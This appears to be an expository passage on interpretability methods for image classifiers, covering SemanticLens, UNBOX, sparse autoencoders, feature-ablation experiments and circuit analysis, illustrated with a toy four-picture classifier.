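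SemanticLens explains one feature extractor with another, CLIP, which nobody fully understands either. This is a limited problem for naming units, because people can check whether each name fits the cropped images. A wrong name also doesn't change the estimate of how much the unit contributed, because that estimate comes from the network under study.

But CLIP's weaknesses carry over to the descriptions. A unit for dogs facing left and a unit for dogs facing right could get almost the same embedding, and two units might be placed close together because their crops both contain logos or writing. Clusters of units on a SemanticLens map show which things CLIP embeds close together, so a unit for snow and a unit for skis could be neighbours even if the classifier never uses them together.

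The names SemanticLens gives units can predict which new images will activate them, but they may do badly for mixed units, which respond to several concepts. If a unit responds to cats, foxes and cars, the average of its examples might fit none of them well. SemanticLens estimates a unit's contribution to the output, so passing the cause test would require changing the unit and measuring the output. The method identifies parts of the mechanism but doesn't explain how the network computes each part from the pixels.

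One can get descriptions of what a classifier responds to without opening it. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) does this using only the classifier's output probabilities. A text-to-image model turns a written description into a picture, the classifier gives the probability of the chosen class, and language models revise the description to raise that probability. After many rounds, the program lists the words that worked best. The team reports that the results compete with those of methods that use the network's internals, and presents this as insight into the classifier's internal reasoning. But if outputs alone can yield equally good descriptions of a class, this seems better evidence that having such a description doesn't show that anyone has understood the network's internals.

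### Splitting activations into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder tries to deal with mixed units by finding better things to describe. It is a small second network, trained to rewrite a list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains such networks on the patch activations of vision transformers. In simplified form, an autoencoder has two steps:

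features = ReLU(encoder weights × activations + bias)

reconstruction = feature 1 × direction 1 + feature 2 × direction 2 + …

Training rewards reconstructions that are close to the original activations and penalises activating many features or activating them strongly. Ideally, each feature then stands for one recognisable thing, and only a few features are active in any patch.

For the four-picture classifier, the directions could be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The cat's embedding, (10, 1), is 10 times the first direction plus 1 times the third. The first direction separates animals from vehicles, and the cat and the car share the third. Setting the first feature to zero gives (0, 1), which leaves "cat" and "car" tied with a score of 2. Setting the third to zero gives (10, 0), which leaves "cat" and "dog" tied with a score of 5. Each edit shows which choice the feature affects,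 which we couldn't tell from the feature's size alone.

Real features don't always have such clear effects. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the researchers trained a convolutional network to recognise types of aircraft and fitted a sparse autoencoder to its last set of patch activations. Some features appeared to follow recognisable patterns in the aircraft. Blurring the parts of a photograph where selected features were active reduced the evidence for the class more than blurring random parts did. The difference was greater when the researchers also blurred the surrounding patches.

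They then suppressed the features inside the network, without altering the photographs. The effects were much smaller, and none of the classifier's final answers changed. Blurring an aircraft's tail removes everything the network could have learned from the tail, whereas deleting one feature leaves the others. If the leading class is 4 points ahead and a feature contributes 0.5 points to that lead, deleting that feature still leaves a lead of 3.5. The features helped locate useful evidence, but the answers didn't depend on any one of them.

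This is a reason not to treat the blurring experiment as proof that the network uses the named features. Blurring tests regions of the photograph, while the direct edit tests the features themselves. Other edits have worked better, including those in *SALVE* that stopped a network from recognising a single class. Whether a feature passes the cause test seems to depend on how much of the evidence it carries, so researchers have to measure this for each feature.

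As with ProtoPNet's boxes, the patch where a feature is active may not contain what activates it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) tests this by adding the original image's patches one at a time to a blank image. The feature's activation recovered much faster when the researchers added patches in order of their estimated influence on it than when they began with the patches where it was most active. A heat map of the feature's activity can therefore highlight the wrong part of the picture. The experiment addresses the link from pixels to features, which the aircraft study leaves open, but it doesn't measure the effect on the classifier's answer.

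*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) tries to show what a feature means by changing it and turning the altered patch embeddings back into an image. If strengthening a feature adds stripes to the image, "stripes" is a plausible name for it. The method needs another trained network to draw the image, so some of what appears may come from that network. Edits to patches often have no direct connection to the prediction, according to the paper, which therefore looks for the patch features that support each feature of the CLS token.

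The choice of features isn't entirely objective either. An autoencoder is trained to minimize reconstruction error, which depends on the scale of each entry in the embedding. Rescaling the entries and adjusting the classifier head to match would leave every prediction the same, but it could change which features the autoencoder finds.

### Tracing the connections

None of these methods fully explains a decision unless someone also works out how the units or features are connected. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) argues that people can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between its neurons. A circuit is a set of connected units that carries out a particular function.

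The four-picture classifier shows what a circuit could add. Suppose the layer before the embedding has four units that output 1 when they detect pointed ears, a long muzzle, a sofa or grass, and 0 otherwise. One extractor computes the second entry of the embedding as

0.4 × ears − 0.4 × muzzle + 0.6 × sofa − 0.6 × grass

and another computes it as ears − muzzle. If the cat is on a sofa and the dog is on grass, both extractors give 1 for the cat and −1 for the dog, so the two maps are identical. But for a cat on grass, the first extractor gives 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the head answers "dog". The second still gives 1, and the head answers "cat".

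Someone who knew these weights could predict the mistake before seeing any photograph of a cat on grass. They could also predict that removing the grass would correct it, because the second entry would rise to 0.4. This explanation would still depend on the four units detecting what their names suggest. To pass the mechanism test completely, it would have to explain those units in the same way, layer by layer, down to the pixels.

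Examining the connections between units can also show what synthesised images miss. In the circuit that Geirhos and colleagues built, the image for unit A shows a doughnut, but the weights show that A takes its value from the feather unit whenever the classifier E detects a photograph. The designers knew what each of the circuit's six units was for. In a trained extractor, people first have to find the relevant units, and many others may make small contributions, as in the aircraft classifier.

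*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes the underlying difficulty as a trade-off between accuracy and ease of understanding. The complete network is a perfectly accurate explanation of itself, but nobody can understand it, while a short sum of understandable features can't reproduce a deep network's behaviour on every input. Most explanations lie in between, and simplify either a few layers for all inputs or the whole network for inputs close to one example. A circuit for "cat" that is small enough to understand will probably also leave something out, so researchers need to test how often its answers differ from the classifier's on new photographs.
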